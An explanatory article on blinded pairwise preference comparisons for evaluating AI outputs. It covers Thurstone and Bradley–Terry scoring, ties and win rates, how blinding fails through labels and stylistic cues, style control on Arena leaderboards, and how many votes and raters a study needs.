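# Blinded pairwise preference comparisons: design, ties, presentation order and differences in rater expertise

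## What is a blinded pairwise comparison, and what does it measure?

In a blinded pairwise comparison, a person looks at two outputs for the same task and reports which is better, without knowing who or what produced either one. Psychologists first used pairwise comparisons to study sensation, and statisticians later worked out how to turn the choices into scores. Companies and researchers who build AI systems now rely on the method for much of their human evaluation, because most people find it easier to choose between two answers than to score either one consistently from day to day.

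### One trial

The best-known example is Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors put their own questions to two large language models (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) and vote on the answers. LMSYS, a research organisation, opened it in April 2023. The paper *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reproduces several real trials, one of which began with a multiple-choice biology question. All plants have a haploid form, with one set of chromosomes, and a diploid form, with two. The models had to identify the change from one form to the other as an alternative life cycle, succession, or an alternation of generations.

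Two answers appeared side by side under the labels "Model A" and "Model B". One gave only the correct option. The other gave the same option, explained the two forms, and said why the remaining options were wrong.

Four buttons appeared below the answers: "A is better", "B is better", "tie" and "both are bad". The visitor was asked only to vote for the better answer. LMSYS supplied no marking scheme because it doubted that so many different people would apply one consistently. Visitors who could not decide could keep chatting with both models until they preferred one. The models' names appeared only after the vote. GPT-4-Turbo had written the short answer and Llama-2-13B-chat the long one. Chiang and colleagues chose this trial because someone could reasonably prefer the short answer, which suits the format of the question, or the long one, which helps a person who is trying to learn the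 material.

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyses a public log that records each trial as a single line. The line contains the names of the two models, the button the voter pressed, the time, a scrambled identifier for the voter and some facts about language and length. It does not include the question, the answers or the voter's reasons. The site is now called Arena, and its battle mode still hides the two models' identities until after the vote, according to its *How It Works* page.

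### From lifted weights to language models

Gustav Fechner, the German physicist whose *Elements of Psychophysics* (1860) founded the experimental study of sensation, repeatedly lifted pairs of weights and noted which felt heavier. Judgments of weight have a right answer, so the share of correct ones shows how finely a person can discriminate.

Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, dropped the need for a right answer. He pointed out in *Psychophysical Analysis* (1927) that people can rank handwriting specimens by excellence just as they can rank weights by heaviness. The method requires only an attribute of which a person can say "more" or "less". This mattered for later work because the excellence of a chatbot's answer, like that of handwriting, can't be measured in physical units such as grams.

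The other main origin of pairwise comparison methods is chess. In 1928, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo published a method for rating players from their wins and losses. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently developed the same model in 1952, and it is now named after them (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023, *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*). The Elo ratings that chess players use today are based on a closely related model.

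Chatbot Arena first ranked models using Elo ratings. The site's launch post, *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), ranked nine models on 4,700 votes from the first week. Elo adjusts both competitors' ratings after every contest. This suits chess players, whose strength changes, but it makes the final ratings depend on the order of the votes. By December 2023, the site had more than 130,000 votes on over 40 models, and LMSYS announced in an update to *Chatbot Arena* (2023) that it was moving to the Bradley–Terry model, which gave it steadier ratings and more precise confidence intervals.

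### The score behind the vote

An observer given the same pair twice does not always give the same answer, and Thurstone treated this inconsistency as information. In his model, each output has a perceived quality that varies from one occasion to the next around a typical value. On each trial, the rater picks the output whose quality seems higher at that moment. The better output nearly always wins when the two typical values are far apart, but when they are close together, the variation often makes the weaker one win.

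Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), wrote the relation as

S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

Here S₁ and S₂ are the typical perceived qualities of the two outputs, and σ₁ and σ₂ measure how much each one varies. The term x₁₂ is the point on a standard normal curve where the area to the left equals the share of votes for output 1. The correlation r covers influences that act on both outputs at once. A rater in a generous mood may see more merit than usual in both, and to the extent that both rise equally, the difference between them doesn't change. A rating out of ten, by contrast, can shift with the rater's mood. Thurstone also noted an opposite effect, in which an unusually fine specimen makes its neighbour look worse and so exaggerates the difference.

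In the simplest version, which Thurstone called Case V and recommended for rough work, the two outputs vary equally and independently. With that common variation as the unit of measurement, the formula shrinks to

S₁ − S₂ = 1.414 x₁₂

The Bradley–Terry model reaches almost the same place with easier arithmetic. It gives each item a positive strength π, and the probability that item i beats item j is

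p = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

The odds of a win, p/(1 − p), are then just πᵢ/πⱼ. If λ stands for the logarithm of π, the model becomes

log [p / (1 − p)] = λᵢ − λⱼ

and λ is the score that appears, after some rescaling, on a leaderboard. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, shows how near the two models are to each other. In both, the probability of a win depends only on the difference between two scores. Thurstone's model passes that difference through a normal curve, while Bradley and Terry's passes it through a logistic one.

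If one output wins 60% of its votes against another, the odds are 3 to 2, and the Bradley–Terry scores differ by the natural logarithm of 1.5, or 0.405. On the Elo scale, where a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one, the same difference is about 70 points. Under Thurstone's Case V, the typical qualities of the two outputs are 0.36 of a standard deviation apart. The weaker output still looks better in 40% of trials because this gap is small compared with the variation around it.

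Scores can also be used to predict results for pairs that nobody has compared. Suppose system A beats system B in 60% of votes and B beats system C in two votes out of three. The odds are 1.5 and 2. Under Bradley–Terry, odds multiply along a chain, so A should beat C at odds of 3 to 1, or 75% of the time. Equivalently, the score differences, 0.405 and 0.693, add up to about 1.099, the natural logarithm of 3. Thurstone's Case V gives 75.3%, and no ordinary study could detect the difference.

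The win rates that Chiang and colleagues published let us check the rule against real votes. GPT-4-Turbo won 68% against GPT-4-0613, an earlier version of the model, which in turn won 59% against Mixtral-8x7B. Multiplying the odds predicts that GPT-4-Turbo would win 75% against Mixtral, and it did win 75% of 1,192 battles. The same calculation through GPT-4-0613 predicts about 85% for GPT-4-Turbo against Llama-2-13B-chat, but the observed figure was 79%. That figure comes from only 157 battles, so the difference could be due to chance, though circular preferences would also break the rule.

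Two items' scores can be compared only if a chain of comparisons connects the items. Cattelan notes that if one study compares only A with B and another compares only C with D, the results don't show how A compares with C, because the two sets of scores have no item in common. Within a connected set, predictions depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, so analysts fix the scale by setting one item's score to zero or by making all the scores sum to zero.

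### Win rate, decisive votes and the preference margin

A vote is decisive if the rater picks one output as better. The win rate is the share of comparisons that an output or system wins, and it is hard to interpret without knowing how the other votes were handled. In the log of nearly 1.8 million battles that Chen and colleagues studied, 64.3% of votes were decisive, 18.7% were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad".

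In 1,000 votes on one pair in those proportions, 386 would go to A, 257 to B and 357 to neither. A would win 60% of the decisive votes and 38.6% of all votes. If each undecided vote counted as half a win, A's win rate would be 56.5%. The Arena launch post reported win rates over non-tied battles only, which corresponds to the 60%.

The preference margin, written δ, is the distance of the win rate among decisive votes from one half. For A it is 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10. A margin of zero means that the raters who chose were evenly split, and the largest possible margin is 0.5. Near an even split, the Bradley–Terry score difference is roughly four times the margin (0.40 for A, against the exact 0.405). The approximation worsens as the margin grows, and at a win rate of 80% it gives 1.2 instead of 1.39. In *Rank Order as a Psychophysical Method*, Thurstone likewise expected the vote to depart slightly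 from .50 when two specimens differed slightly in value and raters saw each of them first equally often.

A win rate depends on the tasks as well as on the two systems being compared. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4-0613 with Llama-2-70b-chat on 30 prompts from each of several topics, using another AI model as the judge. GPT-4-0613's win rate was 96.7% on programming small games in Python and 53.3% on film recommendations. An overall win rate for those two systems would depend heavily on the share of prompts from each topic.

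### What the number leaves out

A win rate doesn't show whether either output was any good. Cattelan observes that two people can make exactly the same choices even if one likes every item and the other dislikes them all.

Chen and colleagues found this happening over time in 1.26 million Arena votes, cast from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed. In their account, a voter rejects both answers if neither reaches a threshold of acceptability, and otherwise picks the better one. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The rise persisted when they compared individual voters with themselves and allowed for measured changes in the prompts. The stronger model's share of the decisive votes fell in the first months of the data, when votes were few, but showed no trend during 2024, staying at about two-thirds.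 So the same margin can go with quite different levels of satisfaction.

A preferred answer is also not necessarily a correct one. To check how reliable visitors' votes were, Chiang and colleagues had graduate students, as experts, re-judge 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2-13B-chat. The students were still blinded, but they had a search engine and instructions to check the facts, and they took three to five minutes per battle. GPT-4-Turbo won in every case, but its win rate rose from 81.2% with visitors to 89.4% with one expert and 86.9% with the other. The researchers attributed most of the gap in agreement between visitors and experts to visitors making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. Votes on factual answers therefore reflect only the errors that raters notice, which may be a small share of the total.

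The size of the benefit to a user is even harder to measure. A high win rate means that raters agree about which output is better, but they can agree almost unanimously about a trivial difference. Ninety raters in a hundred might prefer the biology answer with the explanation, yet a student who only had to tick a box would get the same mark with either. Thurstone made a more technical version of this point in *Equally Often Noticed Differences*. He constructed three specimens so that the middle one beats the lowest in 71% of judgments and the highest beats the middle one in 71% as well, although one gap in quality is 1.5 times as large as the other. The win rates are equal because perceived quality varies more between the specimens with the larger gap. A win rate therefore measures a difference relative to the variation in perceived quality. To learn how much the difference matters to users,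 a study has to measure something else, such as whether they finished the task.

Even with the same outputs, a study's design can change its result. The response options matter. Arena offers two ways of declining to choose, whereas the *Voting* rules of TTS Arena, a site that compares synthetic voices, allow "One choice, no skips", so hesitant raters must still vote for one of the voices. Presentation order matters too, because one output has to appear first or on the left, and some raters may favour that position regardless of the output. The result also depends on who the raters are. Chiang and colleagues expected Arena's voters to be mostly hobbyists and researchers interested in language models. Thurstone was willing to pool a group's judgments as long as the group was not "split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features of the specimens. A rater pool that mixes biology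 teachers with people who just want the answer may well be split in that way over the length of an explanation.

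## What must be hidden from raters, and how can blinding fail?

Blinding is meant to keep a rater's opinion of the source from affecting the vote. Names are easy to hide, but an output's wording, layout and speed of arrival can also reveal its source. Even when blinding works, raters may favour the longer answer.

### What a label does to a vote

Researchers measure the influence of a source label by changing the label while keeping the text the same. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, did this with Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one incident on a bus in 99 styles. They took 30 of the retellings in English translation and had GPT-4 write a version of each. 556 people each compared five pairs and picked the passage that better matched the named style. One group saw only "A" and "B", another saw true labels, and a third saw the labels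 swapped, so that GPT-4's passages appeared under Queneau's name.

People chose GPT-4's passage 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with true labels and 61.5% with swapped labels. The passages were the same throughout, so the 13.7-point gap between the two labelled groups is the effect of the label. That gap is more than twice the blinded raters' preference for GPT-4, which was 5.3 points above 50%. A study that showed true labels would have missed this preference, because 47.8% was not reliably different from an even split.

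The same task produced a larger shift in 13 AI models acting as judges. They chose GPT-4's passage 49.4% of the time without labels, 29.8% with true labels and 64.1% with swapped ones. The models' bias persisted when Haverals and Martin replaced the names Queneau and GPT-4 in the labels with "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", so Queneau's fame doesn't explain it. His fame may explain some of the human result, since the follow-up tested only the models.

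Model judges also respond to the names of particular AI systems. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) reports a test that swapped the names of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Gemini's preference for texts labelled as Claude's rose from 11.3% to 51.4%. Comparisons between two AI models should therefore hide which model wrote each text, as well as whether the text was written by a human or an AI.

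Other experiments with people have found weaker effects. In *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content* (2025), 846 participants chose between human answers from Quora and Stack Overflow and AI answers to the same questions. Half of them saw where each answer came from. Both groups mostly chose the AI answers, but knowing the source raised the log-odds of choosing the human answer by 0.109, or about 2.7 percentage points near an even split. The statistical significance of that shift is doubtful because the analysis clustered its standard errors by gender, which gives far fewer clusters than the method needs.

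Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, found no reliable effect of author labels on ratings. Their 254 participants each read one AI-written story of about 200 words, labelled with a human author's name, Claude's name or no name. Average ratings out of seven were 4.72 with the human name, 4.52 with Claude's and 4.37 with none. The study was too small to detect effects of that size, so it doesn't rule out a modest penalty for stories labelled as AI-written. The label did change how long readers thought the story took to write, from 148 minutes when a person was named as the author to six minutes when Claude was. The effect on ratings may have been weak because each reader saw only one story and one label, whereas a pairwise comparison puts two labels side by side and makes the contrast hard to ignore.

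### Cues other than the name

A response can reveal which model wrote it by naming the model or its maker. For Chatbot Arena, LMSYS searched conversations for words such as "Claude" and "OpenAI" and removed any conversation that contained them. A keyword search misses indirect hints, such as a model's description of its own abilities.

Layout and length are harder to control. Organisers can show both outputs in the same typeface, ask every system for plain text, and set a common word limit. In its comparison of code-editing models, Arena gave all models the same maximum output length. Stricter rules make the outputs look more alike, but they also change what raters are comparing. If a system that normally answers in a table has to write paragraphs, the result no longer reflects what its users would get.

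A regular user may recognize a system by its speed, and speed can also sway the vote directly. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a code editor extension that shows programmers two completions from different models, one above the other in random order. The extension holds back the faster completion until both are ready. Everyone therefore waits for the slower model, and programmers were less likely to choose either completion as the wait grew. The team responded by pairing fast models more often, which cut the median wait from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds. Their ranking doesn't account for speed, which a programmer choosing a tool would care about.

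A file's name, author field, creation date or format may reveal its source to raters. This is a risk in GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI models on professional work, where raters compare finished products such as documents and spreadsheets. Organisers can convert both files to one format, rename them and clear their metadata before a rater opens them.

### Recognising a model from its text

Even after all this, software can recognise a model from its wording with high accuracy. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier on answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. It identified the right model for 97.1% of new answers, against 20% by chance. In a separate test with four smaller models, accuracy was 96.3%. It fell only to 93.0% when the models had to write one short paragraph, and to 91.4% when they had to use plain text. The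 classifier was less accurate at distinguishing four sizes of the same model, reaching 59.8% against 25% by chance.

Some current AI models can do this without such training. According to *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), Anthropic's Fable 5.2 named the right laboratory for 99.3% of Claude's texts and for every text from OpenAI and Google. Google's Argon recognised 94.7% of its own laboratory's texts, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash recognised none of its own laboratory's.

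Hiding the name of the model that wrote a response is weak protection when the rater is also an AI model, because the rater may recognise the source from the text. Recognising the source doesn't necessarily affect its vote. Human raters probably recognise much less, but people who use one chatbot every day may learn its habits, so researchers have to measure how well their own raters can identify the source.

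### Testing whether blinding held

The simplest test of blinding is to ask raters, after they have voted, which source they think produced each output. Asking earlier would draw their attention to the source. With two possible sources, random guesses are right half the time on average, and 100 independent guesses will usually include between 40 and 60 correct ones.

Clinical trials have more developed measures, because patients and doctors often guess who received the real treatment. The Bang index, published in 2004, gives a separate figure for each arm of a trial:

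Bang index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) / all responses, including "don't know"

Random guessing should give a score of about 0, while 1 means that everyone guessed correctly and −1 that everyone guessed wrongly. The measure can be adapted to pairwise comparisons by treating trials with system A on the left as one arm and trials with system B on the left as the other. For example, if the two systems are an AI model and a human writer, raters would say which one they think is on the left.

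| Actually on the left | Guess "AI" | Guess "human" | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Human writer | 35 | 45 | 20 |

The index is (50 − 30)/100 = 0.20 when the AI model is on the left and (45 − 35)/100 = 0.10 when the human writer is on the left. Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, give 0.2 as a strict cut-off for acceptable blinding and 0.3 as a looser one. The 95% interval for the 0.20 figure is about 0.03 to 0.37, so these raters probably had some information about the source, though perhaps not much.

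The older James index, from 1996, gives one figure for the whole study. For two sources it can be written as

J = ½ [1 + D + (1 − D)(O − E)/E]

where D is the share of "don't know" responses, O is the share of wrong guesses among people who guessed, and E is the share of wrong guesses expected by chance. Here D is 0.20, O is 65/160 or 0.406, and E is 0.50, which makes J about 0.53. The index is 0 if everyone guesses correctly and 1 if everyone answers "don't know". The usual cut-off is 0.5, so the blinding just passes.

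Petroff, Bacak and colleagues (2024) show in *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* that the James and Bang indices can both mislead. The James index is 0.5 if everyone guesses at random, but it is also 0.5 if half the participants know the answer and the rest say "don't know". The Bang index can mislead when both groups make the same assumption about their treatment. In one acupuncture trial, 33 of 44 patients who received real acupuncture believed it was real, as did 36 of 45 who received a sham. The Bang indices were 0.50 and −0.60, which look alarming, yet the patients' beliefs barely depended on the treatment they received.

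They propose instead subtracting the share of people who guess "A" in arm B from the share who guess "A" in arm A. They also suggest dropping the "don't know" option, because its use depends heavily on how staff ask the question. At two sites of the same heart trial, 29% and 72% of patients chose it. If the "don't know" responses in the table are split evenly, this simple index is 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15.

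A large study can detect a leak that hardly matters. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues reanalysed a trial in which cardiologists guessed whether an AI system or a sonographer had made the initial reading of a scan. Of the 1,975 guesses, 57% were correct, clearly more than chance. But the cardiologists answered "don't know" in another 1,520 cases, and the Bang index values were only 0.07 and 0.09, so the size of the leak is more informative here than its statistical significance.

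### Why a correct guess may not mean a leak

Suppose that raters can't recognise AI writing but believe that AI writes better than people do, so they always guess that the AI model produced the output they preferred. If the model wins 70% of the votes, they'll be right about the source 70% of the time, and the Bang index will be about 0.40. Their only clue to the source is the difference in quality that the study set out to measure.

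Petroff and colleagues describe the same problem in medicine, where patients may guess their treatment because they feel it working. They recommend asking patients for their guess soon after treatment begins, before its effects can influence the answer. Raters in pairwise comparisons can't be asked at an equivalent point, because they learn about the quality and the possible source by reading the same text.

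Comparing raters' guesses with their votes helps a little. The imaginary raters above would be right every time they voted for the AI model and wrong every time they voted against it. If raters recognised the source by some feature unrelated to their preference, they would be right about equally often whichever way they voted. But a link between votes and guesses is still ambiguous. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reports that people shown unlabelled art tended to attribute the works they liked to humans, and notes that only an experiment that manipulates liking or belief can show which causes the other. The label experiments do this by changing what raters believe.

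Raters may also recognise the source of an answer without judging it differently. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), therapists and users of a language model guessed who wrote the answers well above chance, but those who could tell the difference did not give reliably different ratings. The estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect. An organiser who finds that raters can identify the source should therefore report this as a risk to the result and, if possible, run a small experiment with swapped labels to measure how much it affects ratings.

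### Length and formatting when the names are hidden

A fully blinded rater can still prefer an answer because it is long or neatly laid out. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten AI agents each train a language model, then asked people to compare the models' answers with the names hidden. The longer answer won 72% of decisive votes.

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed a much larger set of 137,293 decisive votes from Compar:IA, a French government site that works like Chatbot Arena. After controlling for which models wrote the answers and for other formatting, they found that answers with one standard deviation more bold text had 19% higher odds of winning. The figure fell to 11% when they also controlled for length and features of the language. Long answers tend to have more bold text and more lists, so the data can't cleanly separate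 the effects of length, bold text and lists.

Raters don't always prefer longer responses. In the code-editing comparison, Arena found that people tended to favour models that wrote shorter ones, perhaps because a programmer has to check every changed line.

Such correlations do not show whether presentation can outweigh a real fault. Wu and Aji tested this in *Style Over Substance* with deliberately flawed answers. Raters judged answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Blinding would not have helped, because the raters were responding to the text itself.

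### Style control

Arena's remedy is statistical. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, add differences in style to the Bradley–Terry model as extra covariates, meaning measured features that may also affect the vote. With length as the only feature, the model becomes

log [p / (1 − p)] = λᵢ − λⱼ + γz

Here z measures how much longer answer i is than answer j, and γ is the strength of the association between length and winning. The analysis calculates z by dividing the difference in length by the combined length of the two answers, so a gap of 20 tokens (the word fragments that models process) counts for far more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. It then puts z on a standard scale and estimates γ together with the models' scores. It can separate γ from the scores because each model's answers are longer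 in some battles than in others. Arena's version also includes headings, lists and bold text.

Suppose that model A beats model B in 60% of votes, a score difference of 0.405, and that A's answers are one standard deviation longer. Arena's published length coefficient in 2024 was 0.249. Subtracting it removes most of A's apparent lead, leaving a difference of 0.156, which corresponds to a 54% win rate between answers of equal length.

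The adjustment changed Arena's rankings when Li and colleagues introduced it in 2024. The small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose. Style control has been the default on Arena's leaderboard since May 2025. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes an extension that also controls for emoji and emotional tone. On the French site in July 2026, style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

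The main objection to style control is that style may be part of what users want. If a student prefers the longer biology answer from Chatbot Arena because of its explanation, the length coefficient will include some of the explanation's value, and style control will remove that value from the model's score. Li and colleagues acknowledge that length may go with better reasoning and that their data are observational.

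In *RSI Arena*, one agent, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, received the votes on its model and three more days to train it. The model's median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508, and its style-controlled rating rose from 207 points below a reference model to 35 below. The extra text may have made the answers more useful, or a simple length term may not capture all the benefit of writing eight times as much, and the votes alone are not enough to determine which.

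To test whether style control brings rankings closer to ability, Zilinskas and colleagues compared the French rankings with seven benchmarks that don't use human votes. On the broadest benchmark, which covered 38 of the models, the rank correlation was 0.717 for the raw ranking, 0.703 after adjusting for formatting, and 0.635 after also adjusting for length and language. The formatting adjustment lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks, but every difference was small enough to be due to chance.

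That gives little reason to treat the adjusted ranking as the true one. Benchmarks don't measure everything users value, so the comparison can't show that the raw ranking is right either. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings. To measure the effect of presentation alone, researchers would need to show people the same content in different layouts, much as the label experiments showed the same passages under different names.

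## How many judgments are needed, and how should pairs and raters be assigned?

The number of votes a study needs depends mainly on how evenly raters are split. A few dozen votes can establish a lopsided preference, but a close one can take thousands. Studies need even more votes if they come from only a few raters or prompts. Organisers first have to decide whether to show raters outputs in pairs.

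### Side by side or one at a time

Raters can also score each output on its own. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*. Professional translators judged machine translations of news articles, from Chinese into English and from English into German, in three ways. In single scoring, they saw one translation at a time and marked every error with its type and severity, and the researchers turned the errors into a score. In paired marking, they did the same with two translations side by side. In simple choice, they saw two translations and said which was better or that the two were about the same, without marking errors. The same three translators judged a given translation in all three ways.

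The researchers measured agreement about which translation was better with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement was low throughout. For Chinese–English, alpha was 0.218 with single scoring, 0.251 with paired marking and 0.238 with simple choice. For English–German, the figures were 0.235, 0.359 and 0.240, so simple choice hardly improved on single scoring.

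The translators marked errors more consistently when they saw two translations together. When two English versions of a Chinese passage shared an error, they marked it in both versions 26.8% of the time with single scoring and 67.5% of the time with paired scoring. In the Chinese–English texts, the number of major accuracy errors they marked also rose from 2,120 to 3,027, although the total number of errors they marked fell from 13,275 to 9,779. Part of the rise came from relabelling style and terminology errors, but a review of 50 passages also found many accuracy errors that the translators hadn't marked before. These differences may not be due to pairing alone, because the translators did the single scoring in 2023 and the paired scoring in 2024, when they had already seen the texts.

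Paired marking took about 20% more time per output than single scoring, and simple choice took about 60% less. All three methods ranked the same system higher in each of the five Chinese–English system pairs. Their results differed on one of the five English–German pairs, where the difference under simple choice was small enough that it could be due to chance. Simple choice therefore seems efficient for a study that only needs to know which system is better.

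Pairwise comparison doesn't always save time over rating. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), comparing captions was not significantly faster than rating them, because each judgment took only about ten seconds and raters spent much of that time reading. Raters agreed with each other more when comparing captions than when rating them.

A study can also combine the two approaches by asking for scores on outputs that appear together. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), professional translators scored English–Japanese translations from 0 to 100, with between one and four on the screen. The time per passage fell from 77.8 seconds with one translation to 55.4 with two and 53.7 with three. Two translators' scores for the same translation differed by 20 points on average when it appeared alone and by 17 when it appeared with two others.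 A strong translation slightly lowered the scores of the others shown with it, the contrast effect that Thurstone described.

Scores also show how badly an answer failed, which votes do not. Levtsov and Ustalov (2025), in *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, added long random strings to 5% of some models' outputs. Two scores based on distance from a correct text ranked the damaged versions near the bottom, but the pairwise ranking hardly changed. Automatic measures picked the winners in this experiment, but the same would happen with human voters, because an answer loses one comparison whether it is disastrous or only slightly worse than the other. If rare failures matter, organisers should count them separately.

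### How many votes a given margin requires

A study has to distinguish a real preference from the luck of an even split. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, uses the standard approximation

n ≈ (z₁ + z₂)² / (4δ²)

where n is the number of decisive votes and δ is the preference margin. Setting z₁ to 1.96 limits the risk of declaring a winner when raters are evenly split to 5%. Setting z₂ to 1.28 gives a 90% chance of detecting a true margin of δ, which statisticians call 90% power. The formula comes from the standard error of a win rate near one half, which is 0.5/√n. The margin has to be 1.96 + 1.28 = 3.24 times as large as this standard error, so

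n ≈ 2.63 / δ²

At a win rate of 56%, the margin is 0.06 and the study needs about 731 decisive votes (2.63/0.0036). If a quarter of comparisons end in ties, it needs about 975 comparisons (731/0.75).

| True win rate | Margin δ | Decisive votes | Comparisons if a quarter are ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.20 | 66 | 88 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 263 | 351 |
| 56% | 0.06 | 731 | 975 |
| 55% | 0.05 | 1,052 | 1,403 |
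| 52% | 0.02 | 6,575 | 8,767 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of votes needed. These vote counts are enough to detect a preference but not to measure it precisely. With 731 votes and an observed win rate of 56%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 60%.

The true margin is unknown before the study, so Lee suggests estimating it from a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive votes. A pilot that small gives only a rough estimate. If A wins 28 of 50 votes, its win rate is 56%, with a 95% interval of 42% to 70%. The study might then need 66 votes, or there might be no preference to find. It is safer to plan for the smallest margin that would affect a decision.

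Lee applied the rule to 34 pairs of models on Chatbot Arena, each with at least 200 decisive votes. The median margin was 0.321, which takes 26 votes to detect. But six pairs (17.6%) had margins of 0.10 or less, with a median of 0.072, which takes about 506 votes. Most of these comparisons therefore needed few votes, but developers are most likely to want an answer about closely matched models, which need many more.

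The same was true of MT-Bench, a set of 80 carefully written questions on which experts compare models' answers. Three of its 15 pairs had margins of 0.10 or less. The median margin of those three was 0.037, which takes nearly 1,900 votes to detect. For image generation, Lee used Pick-a-Pic, a collection of votes on pictures made from the same prompt, and found margins of 0.10 or less in 14.2% of 5,016 comparisons. For code, the share was 41% of 66 model pairs on BigCodeArena, where voters can run the programs they are judging. Both shares are rough because some of these image and code comparisons had as few as ten decisive votes, which gives a standard error of about 16 points.

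Lee offers weak evidence that carefully chosen questions make differences easier to detect. The argument relies on models' win rates varying less from prompt to prompt on MT-Bench than on Arena. But Arena prompts almost never repeat, so a prompt's win rate usually comes from one vote and is either 0 or 1, which exaggerates the variation. The median margin was also slightly smaller on MT-Bench, at 0.285, though the two sets contain different pairs of models.

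An inconclusive result is not evidence that two systems are equally good. If raters truly prefer A 56% of the time, a study with 200 decisive votes has only about a 40% chance of detecting that preference. Lee recommends reporting the smallest margin that a study could reliably detect, which for 200 decisive votes is about 11 percentage points above 50%. To show that two systems are nearly equal, researchers must decide in advance the largest margin they would ignore, then collect enough votes for the whole confidence interval to lie within it. If that margin is 5 points either way, they need at least 385 decisive votes, even if the votes split evenly.

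### When votes come in clusters

The rule assumes that votes are independent, but votes from the same rater usually aren't. Someone who likes long answers will tend to favour the wordier system. Votes on the same prompt are related too, because the raters all see the same strengths and mistakes.

The design effect is the factor by which clustering increases the number of votes a study needs:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

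Here m is the number of votes per rater and ρ is the correlation between two votes by the same rater. With 20 votes per rater and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. This raises the 731 decisive votes needed for a 56% win rate to about 1,425, which requires about 1,900 comparisons if a quarter are ties.

Each additional vote from the same rater adds less information than the last. If votes from the same rater have a correlation of 0.05, 20 votes from one rater are worth about 10 independent votes, 100 are worth about 17, and no number is worth more than 20. Ten raters therefore can't supply more than the equivalent of 200 independent votes, so a study that needs 731 has to recruit more raters.

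Lee checked for clustering by prompt on Arena and found that it made no difference, but more than 99.9% of prompts appeared only once for a given pair of models, so there were hardly any clusters. Lee didn't test for clustering by rater.

Researchers can resample raters, a form of the bootstrap, to allow for clustering without estimating ρ. In a study with 50 raters, the analyst draws 50 raters at random with replacement, so some appear twice or more and others not at all. Each time a rater is drawn, all of that rater's votes are included. The analyst recalculates the win rate, repeats the process several thousand times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval. Resampling prompts works the same way. To allow for clustering by both rater and prompt, the analyst draws raters and prompts separately and weights each vote by the number of times its rater was drawn multiplied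 by the number of times its prompt was drawn.

Ignoring who cast which vote can make a result look more certain than it is. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, showed this with a dataset in which 123 people each rated the same 350 chatbot conversations for safety. They simulated two models, one slightly worse than the other, and tested the difference in accuracy with 5,000 ratings. The p-value was 0.045 when they resampled whole raters and 0.019 when they drew raters afresh for each conversation. In a second dataset, the raters in each group all judged the same batch of 20 social media comments. When the analysis ignored the batches, 500 ratings seemed enough to detect a difference in accuracy, but accounting for them raised the number to 2,500. These were ratings of single items, so the figures don't apply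 directly to pairwise votes, but votes from the same person raise the same problem.

### More prompts or more votes per prompt

Spreading a fixed number of votes over more prompts usually gives a more precise overall win rate. Suppose raters are evenly split overall, but the win rate varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 20 points. One vote on each of 1,000 prompts gives a standard error of 1.6 points, while ten votes on each of 100 prompts give 2.5 points. The extra votes per prompt reduce uncertainty about those 100 prompts but not about how the systems would do on others.

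Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, collected nearly 140,000 ratings of translations and repeatedly sampled them to simulate new studies. Rating each translation once produced more repeatable rankings than rating half as many documents twice.

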